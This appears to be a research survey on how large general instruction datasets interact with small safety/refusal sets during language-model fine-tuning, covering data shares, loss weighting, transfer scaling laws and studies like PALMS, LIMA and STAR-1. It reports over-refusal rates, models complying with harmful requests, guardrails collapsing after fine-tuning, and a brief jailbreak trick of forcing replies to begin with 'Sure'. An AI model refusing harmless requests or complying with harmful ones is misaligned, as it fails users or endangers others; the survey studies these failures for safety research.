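# How general instruction data affects safety training from small curated datasets

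## How a small safety set and a large instruction set meet in training

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers. Nearly all of these pairs cover ordinary topics such as recipes, code or history, and are called general instruction data. A much smaller safety set pairs harmful or sensitive requests with the answers the developer wants, which are often refusals. A few hundred refusals may appear alongside tens of thousands of ordinary answers, which affect what the model learns from the refusals. The ordinary answers can make it easier for the model to learn when to refuse, or they can dilute the safety training. They can also keep the model from refusing harmless requests, and they can undo the safety training if they come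 later.

### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Afterward it can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably follow or refuse instructions. The open models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Midtraining continues in the same way on selected documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages that mixes more specialized data with general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and deliberately included some instruction data, so a model can be trained on requests and answers well before the stage meant to teach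 it to respond to them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers to requests. The loss for each answer token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and training lowers this loss. Request tokens usually do not count toward the loss, as *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model from before this stage as the reference. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open recipe with SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

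Many academic experiments fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used thin matrices of rank 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.2%. This greatly restricts how the model can change, so a result from LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends LoRA for safety training on the grounds that it does less harm to general performance.

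### What the two sets contain

Alpaca, a widely used general dataset, consists of instructions with answers that an OpenAI model wrote. In a typical entry, the instruction is to give three tips for staying healthy, and the answer is a short list about diet, exercise and sleep.

Bianchi and colleagues built their safety set from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an earlier chatbot. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, then reviewed the responses by hand. One of the milder instructions is "Compose a list of the worst insults." The response is a refusal with a reminder that it is better to be kind.

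The two entries have the same format, a request and an answer, and training applies the same loss to both. Any special effect the insult example has on the model comes from what its text says, how often it appears and what surrounds it.

### Three arrangements

In a mixed run, developers shuffle the two sets together and train once. Bianchi and colleagues did this with 20,000 Alpaca examples and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Large projects do it too. In the supervised fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts are safety prompts.

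When general data comes first, the model learns to follow instructions and then goes through a separate safety stage, which can include more than refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a safety stage that combines refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests and some general data.

With safety first, the general data arrives after the model has already learned to refuse. This happens whenever a company releases a chat model and a customer adapts it to some task. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, reproduced the situation from scratch. They trained a base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 safety examples, and afterwards fine-tuned it on Alpaca or on a set of chat summaries, among other tasks. (Their first stage is itself a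 mixed run, so the arrangements can nest.)

An inequality from Liu and colleagues helps explain why the order of training matters. They wrote it for pretraining and fine-tuning, but the reasoning holds for any two smooth losses. To a first approximation, a training step of size η that lowers the general loss changes the safety loss by −η times the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product is positive when both losses fall in similar directions and negative when those directions conflict. The inequality also includes a term that grows with the square of the step size and can only loosen the bound.

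If safety training comes first, every later step uses only general data. That data may happen to preserve the refusals, but if the safety loss rises, no later example trains the model to bring it back down. If general training comes first, the final steps use only safety data, and the general data affects the result only through the starting weights it produces. In a mixed run, both datasets shape the weights throughout training.

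### Number and share

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the objective of a mixed run as one average over the union of the general and safety data. Separating the two parts gives

L = (n_s L_s + n_g L_g) / (n_s + n_g)

where n_s and n_g are the numbers of safety and general examples, and L_s and L_g are the average losses per example on each set. The weight on the safety loss is n_s / (n_s + n_g), which is the safety share.

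If 500 safety examples are mixed with 20,000 general ones, they make up 2.4% of the training data. Training updates the model's weights once per batch, and with the batch size of 128 that Bianchi and colleagues used, an average batch would contain about three safety examples. They trained for four epochs, or passes through the data, so the model would train on each safety example four times, for 2,000 exposures in total.

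If the general set becomes ten times larger and the safety set stays the same, the safety share drops to 0.25%. The average batch then holds 0.3 safety examples, and roughly seven batches in ten contain none. Four epochs of training still include 2,000 safety examples, counting repeats, because each epoch covers the whole safety set regardless of what else is in the data.

| Safety examples | General examples | Safety share | Safety examples per batch of 128 | Batches in four epochs | Safety examples shown |
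|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 | 2.4% | 3.1 | about 640 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 200,000 | 0.25% | 0.3 | about 6,270 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 200,000 | 2.4% | 3.1 | about 6,410 | 20,000 |

The top two rows have the same number but different shares. The bottom row has the same share as the top row, but their numbers differ tenfold.

Over the whole run, the 500 safety examples add up to about 16 full batches of direct training toward refusal, whichever general set accompanies them. The general examples add up to 625 batches in the smaller run and 6,250 in the larger. If the general gradients are on average unrelated to the safety gradient, the extra general batches have little effect on refusal, and the result should depend mainly on the number of safety examples. If the general gradients oppose the safety gradient, the result should depend heavily on the safety examples' share of the training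 data. This argument is only a sketch, since gradients change as a model learns, and experiments that vary the general data are needed to determine which case holds.

This analysis assumes a fixed number of epochs. If a developer instead fixes the number of batches to limit computing costs, adding general data reduces both the number of exposures to safety examples and their share of the training data. After 640 batches, the run with 200,000 general examples would have shown the model only about 205 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues also checked the model every 50 steps and kept the version with the best validation loss, so the model they tested may have had fewer than the nominal 2,000 exposures.

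Most experiments change the number of safety examples and their share of the training data at the same time. Going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples alongside a fixed 20,000 general ones raises the safety share from 0.5% to 9.1%. *GR-SAP* (2026) fixes the total at N examples and draws rN of them from safety data, so every increase in the safety set also removes general examples. In the Manacá project, the developers expanded the refusals to 1,539 but kept the same number of general examples. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled, which could be due to either the added refusals or the smaller general share. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* comes closer to isolating the effect of share by keeping 4,000 safety examples fixed and varying the general ones from 4,000 to 20,000.

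### Short answers in a token average

The safety share counts examples, but the usual SFT loss averages over tokens, and refusals tend to be short. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and an ordinary answer has 200. In the run with 500 safety examples and 20,000 general ones, refusals then make up 20,000 of about 4 million answer tokens, so their weight in the loss is 0.5%, about a fifth of their 2.4% share of examples. This weight would be even smaller if the general answers contained thousands of tokens of written-out reasoning.

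*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes the alternative of averaging the loss within each conversation and then across conversations, which gives a short answer the same total weight as a long one. NVIDIA used the token average in a first stage of SFT and found that the model had become markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. A second stage with the per-conversation average fixed this. The report does not test refusals separately, but they are also short outputs, so the choice of average affects their weight in the same way.

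It can be hard to tell which average an experiment used. When a batch does not fit in memory, software splits it into pieces and combines the results. Several popular programs did this by averaging within each piece and then averaging those averages. *Tulu 3* shows that, with one example per piece, this method weights every example equally, whereas the same code weights every token equally when the batch is not split. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, two widely used training programs still had this fault in 2026. Two groups could therefore train on identical data with the same nominal settings and give their refusals different weights.

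### Measuring the result

Three measures recur in this literature. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as the probability of unsafe content given a toxic prompt. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. These prompts often use adversarial wording, such as an added instruction to begin the reply with "Sure". Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, typically because it resembles a harmful one.

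A model that refused every prompt would score a perfect 0% on harmful compliance and ASR, but it would be useless, and only its 100% over-refusal rate would show this. The standard test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (2023), a collection of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. *XSTest* attributes refusals of such prompts to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. A small safety set makes this more likely because "shoot" and "kill" may appear in it only in prompts paired with refusals.

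Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models (r = −0.03), so one rate can't be inferred from the other. On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

All of these rates depend on how a study decides that an answer is harmful. Studies use lists of refusal phrases, trained classifiers or another language model as judge, and the results can differ a lot. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight such evaluators to identical outputs. For the same 520 responses from Llama-3, one classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. The first classifier rated Llama-3 safer than Llama-2 and the second rated it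 less safe, while human labels showed little difference between the models. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges had an agreement score of only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Refusal detectors fail in simpler ways. For one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "No" or "I am sorry". Their own model answer about insults begins "As an AI language model", so the test would not count it as a refusal.

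*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly. Papers on safety tuning use different prompts, attacks and judges, so an ASR of 5% in one paper and 10% in another does not establish which model is safer. Changes within a single study that keeps the prompts and judge the same are better evidence, though it still helps to check whether a second judge agrees.

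## Measuring how much a large dataset is worth to a small one

A model that has already trained on a large dataset usually needs fewer examples from a small one to learn the behavior the developer wants. Researchers call this effect transfer. The large dataset is the source and the small one is the target. In safety training, the target is the safety set, and the source is the general instruction data or the pretraining text.

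### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed transfer as an amount of data. They trained some models only on Python code, starting from random weights. They trained others first on English text, or on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, and then on Python. They then tested how well each model predicted Python files it had not seen.

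Suppose a model that started with text reaches a certain loss after 1 million characters of Python, while a from-scratch model of the same size needs 50 million characters to get there. The text was then worth 49 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this number the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k (D_F)^α N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters used in fine-tuning, N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. "Scarce" means at most a tenth of the Python needed to bring the model within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python.

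| Trained first on | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, with text as the source, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7. Multiplying these together and by 19,000 gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 475 times the Python the model trained on. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 off their measured curve for the same case, so the fitted formula can be off by a factor of two at a single point.

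With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by only about half. The multiplier therefore falls steeply:

| Python for fine-tuning | Multiplier after text | Multiplier after text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 475 | 1,800 |
| 3 million characters | 72 | 230 |

Transfer matters most when the target set is tiny, and a source that resembles the target is worth several times more than one that doesn't. Model size matters too. A tenfold larger model raises D_T about 2.4 times, and getting the same gain from data would take roughly a hundred times more Python. (Larger models also seem to learn more from very small sets of examples about values.)

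The text-trained models might have benefited simply because web text contains some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger ones predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much, adding another 0.3% would have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the original benefit must have come from the non-Python text.

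Safety sets are about as small as the Python set in the example. For instance, 2,000 refusals of 40 tokens each come to 320,000 characters, at four characters per token. General instruction data also has the same request-and-answer format as a safety set, much as other programming languages share structure with Python. This analogy suggests that general instruction data should be a valuable source, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target and didn't test any request-and-answer data.

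### What more target data buys

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried five targets. Barnett took 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on small pieces of every dataset. The results fit this formula:

L = (A p^(−a) + G) f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of target data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the loss that only target data can reduce.

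The value of target data varied widely. The exponent b ranged from 0.059 for recent mathematics papers to 0.228 for the genome of a house cat. Ten times as much target data would cut the avoidable loss by about 13% on the mathematics papers and about 41% on the genome. The transfer gap ranged from 0.166 for the mathematics papers to 2.570 for an encyclopedia of invented people. These fits come from pieces of only 10 to 1,100 tokens, so they may not hold for larger sets.

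The gap for the cat genome was 0.548, less than half that of a statistics textbook, although DNA looks nothing like the pretraining text. Barnett explains that the genome has little structure to learn, so little is left to learn after pretraining. Refusals could also have a small gap, in their case because they rely on stock phrases that any pretrained model can predict easily. The gap might only reflect this easy wording, and wouldn't show that the model had learned which requests to refuse.

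Very small target sets cause another problem. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarization and general instructions, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. At the small end, each doubling of the data reduced the loss only slightly. Later doublings reduced it more, until the curve settled into the usual power law. They account for this with a term for what the model already knows about the task, D_l:

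L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples barely affect the loss. This version cut the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007.

Lin and colleagues argue that the Python study missed this early phase because its smallest datasets already held about 100,000 samples. But those samples are tokens, enough for only about 2,500 short refusals, so the comparison is loose. Still, many safety sets have a few hundred examples, and researchers who stopped at 300 could see almost no improvement in loss and wrongly conclude that 2,000 wouldn't help either.

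### Instruction datasets trained together

In the studies above, the source came first and the target second. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to instruction datasets that a model trains on at the same time. If a domain such as mathematics or safety has N_i tokens and all the other domains together have R, they treat the model as though it had

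N_i + k_i R^(α_i)

tokens for that domain, and they predict its loss from this total.

In this formula, a domain's share of the data has no effect of its own. Li and colleagues assume that k_i is positive, so if the safety set stays fixed and the general set grows, the effective amount of safety data can only rise. This assumption rules out dilution, so the formula can't be used to test for it. Their fitting runs are also limited, because each one changes the size of one domain and holds the others constant. This can show how much the other data was worth at the size where it was held, but not how its worth changes as it grows.

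The transfer they estimate is also small. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are worth about 340 tokens of general instruction data, according to their fitted values. If that is right, the huge multipliers in the Python study mostly reflect the value of pretraining to a model that would otherwise be trained from scratch, and another instruction dataset adds much less to a model that is already pretrained.

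In a medical test with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, a mix of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions reached 76.8% accuracy on medical questions, compared with 76.4% for medical data alone. The difference is too small to show that the general data helped. But replacing about two-thirds of the medical data with general instructions did no visible harm, which suggests that the replaced data had been adding very little.

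### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Earlier training can hurt performance when target data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the Python that should have been enough. They call this ossification because the weights seem to have set in a form that adapts poorly. They did little tuning for this situation and caution that large models may behave differently. A safety set is also hundreds of times smaller than the datasets where the problem appeared.

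Long pretraining can also hurt performance after fine-tuning on ordinary datasets. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline by 3 trillion tokens.

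In experiments with much smaller models, Springer and colleagues traced the decline to growing sensitivity to weight changes. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more its performance fell after a weight change of a given size, even when the change was random noise. Unlike an ossified model, which fails to learn the new material, a sensitive model may learn it but lose other abilities. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task. For safety training, this could mean that training on the same few thousand refusals makes a heavily pretrained model lose more of its general ability than a lightly pretrained one.

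Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, estimated when such a decline should begin. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages and periodically tested how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. Extra training helped at first and eventually hurt. The turning point came later for larger models, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.83. They extrapolated that it would come at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

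The first figure roughly agrees with the OLMo-1B result. The second implies that Llama-3-8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, would be well past its turning point. But this extrapolates to a model more than 20 times the size of the largest one Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. Each of their tests also used 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is very different from a few hundred refusals.

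*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) included a small safety set. The study varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with long pretraining, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 worsened the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71. However, the model trained at 1.0 did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

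Han and colleagues also repeated Bianchi and colleagues' mixed runs, with 300 to 2,000 safety examples. Pretraining with more than the default weight decay helped here too, making answers to 100 malicious instructions less harmful. A developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss may therefore pick a worse starting point for safety training. The evaluation included only harmful requests, though, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

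### Why loss does not settle refusal

The transfer formulas all predict loss, and loss on refusals is a poor guide to whether a model refuses. For example, suppose the first token of a 40-token refusal commits the model to refusing. One model gives that token a probability of 60% and each later token 90%, for an average loss of 0.115. Another gives the first token 30% and each later token 92%, for an average loss of 0.111. The second model has the lower loss because it predicts the rest of the refusal better, but when its answers are sampled, it begins this refusal only half as often.

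Li and colleagues compared loss with a safety score. They trained three models on the Tülu 3 instruction data, which includes a safety domain, using four different sets of domain proportions. Better results mean lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and a higher safety score.

| Proportions | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity / score | Llama-3.1-70B: perplexity / score | Qwen2.5-32B: perplexity / score |
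|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.355 / 43.9 | 2.214 / 47.4 | 2.433 / 53.5 |
| Equal tokens per domain | 2.670 / 41.4 | 2.312 / 49.0 | 2.546 / 56.4 |
| Equal examples per domain | 3.171 / 43.9 | 2.380 / 51.8 | 2.491 / 54.3 |
| Chosen by their formula | 2.235 / 45.3 | 2.231 / 52.7 | 2.239 / 56.1 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the mix with the lowest perplexity also had the best score. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the mix with the lowest perplexity had the worst score, and for Qwen, the mix with the highest perplexity had the best. The score averages a toxicity test and a truthfulness test, neither of which measures refusal. The mismatch might reflect a poor choice of benchmark, but even then, low loss on safety answers failed to carry over to the related behaviors of avoiding toxicity and being truthful.

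Like harmful compliance, loss on a typical safety set is measured only on requests that call for caution, so it can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. This also undermines the from-scratch comparison behind D_T. A model trained from random weights only on refusals could reach a low loss by memorizing stock phrases, without understanding any of the requests. The comparison would then make pretraining look nearly worthless for refusal, even though pretraining supplies the ability to tell requests that call for caution from harmless ones.

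Transfer can also teach a model the wrong habit. Alpaca contains many requests for lists, with answers that supply them. A model trained on these examples becomes better at understanding "Compose a list of the worst insults", but also more likely to write the insults. Nearly every example in a general instruction dataset teaches the model to comply, and a strong enough habit of complying can be hard to remove with later preference training. The Python study had no equivalent conflict, because English text doesn't teach a model to avoid writing Python.

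To adapt D_T to safety, researchers could train one model with general data and one without, then count how many more safety examples the second needs to match the first on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. If the general data mostly taught the first model to comply, the second would need fewer examples and D_T would be negative. The original formula can't give a negative value because all its terms are positive.

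## Very small curated sets on top of pretraining

If pretraining already gives a model most of what it needs, a developer should be able to change its behavior with a tiny set of examples and little or no general instruction data. Several groups have tried this with sets of 80 to 1,500 examples. In their experiments, transfer comes mainly from pretraining or from an already capable model.

### Eighty answers about values

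This line of work began at OpenAI with *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* by Solaiman and Dennison (2021). They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. On human appearance, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards and treat beauty as subjective.

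Solaiman and Dennison then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and science, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly. A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words, following outlines for the ten targeted questions. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the resulting model's output was worse and more biased. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these questions and answers for two epochs. At four examples per batch, the largest model received only 40 weight updates.

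Training on any well-written text might improve a model's answers, so they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They tested every model on 40 new questions. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. An automatic tool scored toxicity. They also measured which words each model most often attached to particular genders, religions and races.

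The models trained on the 80 answers did better than both the base and control models on ratings and toxicity. The average rating rose from 2.55 to 4.35 for human characteristics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. In the word test, some slurs disappeared, but some new stereotypes appeared. Most scores on general ability stayed within 1% of the base model's.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had learned more than particular answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect the models drew on similar text from pretraining. But the control passages were not questions and answers, so part of the advantage could come from learning to answer questions in a measured, encyclopedic tone. Most of the published test questions ask for an opinion, an explanation or advice, so the results are weak evidence about refusal.

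The improvement grew with model size, but the larger base models were also more toxic, which left more to improve. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that larger models may need fewer examples, but they trained every size on the same 80 examples. They varied the number only in early trials with the largest model, where punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question leveled off at about 60 examples. Those are mostly measures of form, and values could take more examples to learn.

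### Thirteen refusals in a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to a general assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same base model trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

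Only 13 of the 1,000 examples (1.3%) involved toxic or malicious requests, and the answers to them refuse fully or partly and explain why. Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 30 potentially sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was implicit.

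Six out of ten is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. A bigger problem is that Zhou and colleagues didn't train a version without the 13 refusals, so some of the safe answers could have come from pretraining or from the polite and careful tone of the other 987 examples. They did make this kind of comparison for conversation, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved the model's replies over several turns. That is good evidence that a few dozen examples can bring out an ability, but *LIMA* has no similar evidence for refusal.

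Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity didn't track the quality of the answers, so they chose the final checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. By then, the model had trained on each refusal five to ten times.

### Refusals without the requests

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the requests from the training data. In their method, response tuning, each training example contains only a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, followed by an answer, so the model can't learn from these examples which answers go with which requests. At test time, the model still receives requests as usual.

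For their safety test, An and colleagues took 1,000 answers from Alpaca, LIMA or Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers. They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' safety set. For comparison, they trained other models on the same answers paired with their requests.

The table below averages their results over the three general sets. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over four test sets. The second is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

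| Refusals added | Gemma-2-9B, with requests | Gemma-2-9B, answers only | Llama-3.1-8B, with requests | Llama-3.1-8B, answers only | Mistral-7B, with requests | Mistral-7B, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 / 9 | 28 / 14 | 29 / 7 | 40 / 11 | 19 / 5 | 21 / 5 |
| 100 | 82 / 17 | 51 / 14 | 80 / 17 | 55 / 18 | 80 / 12 | 43 / 9 |
| 200 | 86 / 23 | 57 / 21 | 86 / 18 | 69 / 22 | 76 / 13 | 37 / 9 |
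| 500 | 88 / 20 | 75 / 23 | 87 / 22 | 73 / 25 | 82 / 13 | 43 / 8 |

The answers-only models were never trained on harmful requests. After training on 500 refusals, Gemma still refused 75% of harmful requests and only 23% of harmless ones, so pretraining must supply much of the ability to tell them apart. The refusals may supply some of it too, because many name the harm, such as violence toward animals. An and colleagues conclude that answers-only models refuse almost as often as models trained on both requests and answers. That is fair for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral refused only 43% of harmful requests, about half its rate when requests were included in training.

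The requests still matter a great deal. In all three models, training on 100 refusals with their requests worked better than training on 500 without them. By analogy with effective data transferred, each refusal with its request was equivalent to more than five without.

When the requests were included, the first 100 refusals produced most of the increase in the refusal rate, and another 400 raised it by seven points at most. But 100 refusals made up 9% of this small training set, compared with only 0.5% of the 20,000-instruction mix of Bianchi and colleagues. An and colleagues kept the general set at 1,000 answers, so they can't show whether 100 refusals would be enough in a larger one.

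Their results are also weak evidence that ordinary instruction data teaches compliance. With no refusals added to the training data, Llama refused 43% of harmful requests after training on Dolly's answers alone, and 22% after training on the requests as well. However, confused replies could explain part of this difference, because the automatic judge counted a reply as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide what the user wanted. After training on all of Dolly, human raters found 13% of the answers-only model's replies to ordinary instructions unacceptable, compared with 3% for the model trained on both requests and answers.

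### A thousand examples for reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its distilled versions, smaller models trained on its output, often comply with harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with 1,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, each with a written safety policy. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for every instruction, with the category's policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers then removed examples one at a time from the most common sources and categories until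 1,000 remained.

Fine-tuning five distilled models on this set raised the share of safe responses on four tests by 40 percentage points on average and lowered the average score on five reasoning tests by 1.1 points. The training took about 40 weight updates, as many as the largest PALMS model received.

SafeChain, an earlier set for reasoning models, has 40,000 examples. Its developers collected a reasoning model's responses and kept those that a safety classifier accepted. Wang and colleagues compared SafeChain with STAR-1 on two models. They also tried 1,000 random SafeChain examples and 1,000 lower-scoring examples from their own pool.

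| Training set | 1.5B model: safety / reasoning | 7B model: safety / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 44.2 | 45.4 / 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 / 41.3 | 67.1 / 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 / 40.0 | 70.6 / 59.7 |
| STAR-1 pool, lower-scoring 1,000 | 76.0 / 41.6 | 83.9 / 57.7 |
| STAR-1 | 90.3 / 43.0 | 93.3 / 57.4 |

At this scale, the content of the examples mattered more than their number. Using 40 times as much data as the 1,000 random SafeChain examples improved safety by only 3.5 to 5.2 points, while replacing those 1,000 examples with STAR-1 improved it by more than 24 points.

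The effect on reasoning is less clear. STAR-1 harmed reasoning less than the full SafeChain did in the smaller model but more in the larger one, where it lowered the average by 3.0 points. However, two extra wrong answers on one of the five tests, which has only 30 problems, account for 1.3 of those points.

Unlike in PALMS, the safety gain shrank as models grew, from 54.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 27.7 at 32 billion. The larger models were safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Training eliminated a similar share of unsafe responses at every size, 85% for the smallest model and 88% for the others. The two studies don't really conflict, because the problem grew with model size in PALMS but shrank here.

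All 1,000 requests in STAR-1 are harmful, so models trained on it also refuse many harmless requests, which the table doesn't show. Two such models answered only 68.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, producing 915 additional examples. With these added, the models answered 78.1% of the harmless prompts, but the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) uses a version of STAR-1 for comparison that includes the harmless examples, for about 2,000 in total.

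### Does fine-tuning only select?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain results like these. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. On this view, a small set works because it selects behavior the model can already produce. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a dominant view of fine-tuning.

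Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea for safety in *R1-ACT*. They showed distilled reasoning models 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and asked whether each was harmful. The models could tell them apart about as well as ordinary chat models. But when given harmful requests without being asked to judge them, the models complied with more than 80%.

In and colleagues then put an instruction before each request, telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Without any training, compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 51.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Both did better than versions trained on SafeChain, which complied with over 70%. This partly supports the hypothesis, since a prompt can't give a model much new knowledge about harm, but the models still complied with about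 half of the harmful requests. In and colleagues didn't report whether the prompt made the models refuse harmless requests.

(The two studies give very different impressions of SafeChain. On the StrongREJECT test, Wang and colleagues rated 65% of a SafeChain-trained 7-billion-parameter model's responses as safe, while In and colleagues found that such a model complied with 68% of the requests. Both could be right if many of the replies went along with a request without containing anything dangerous.)

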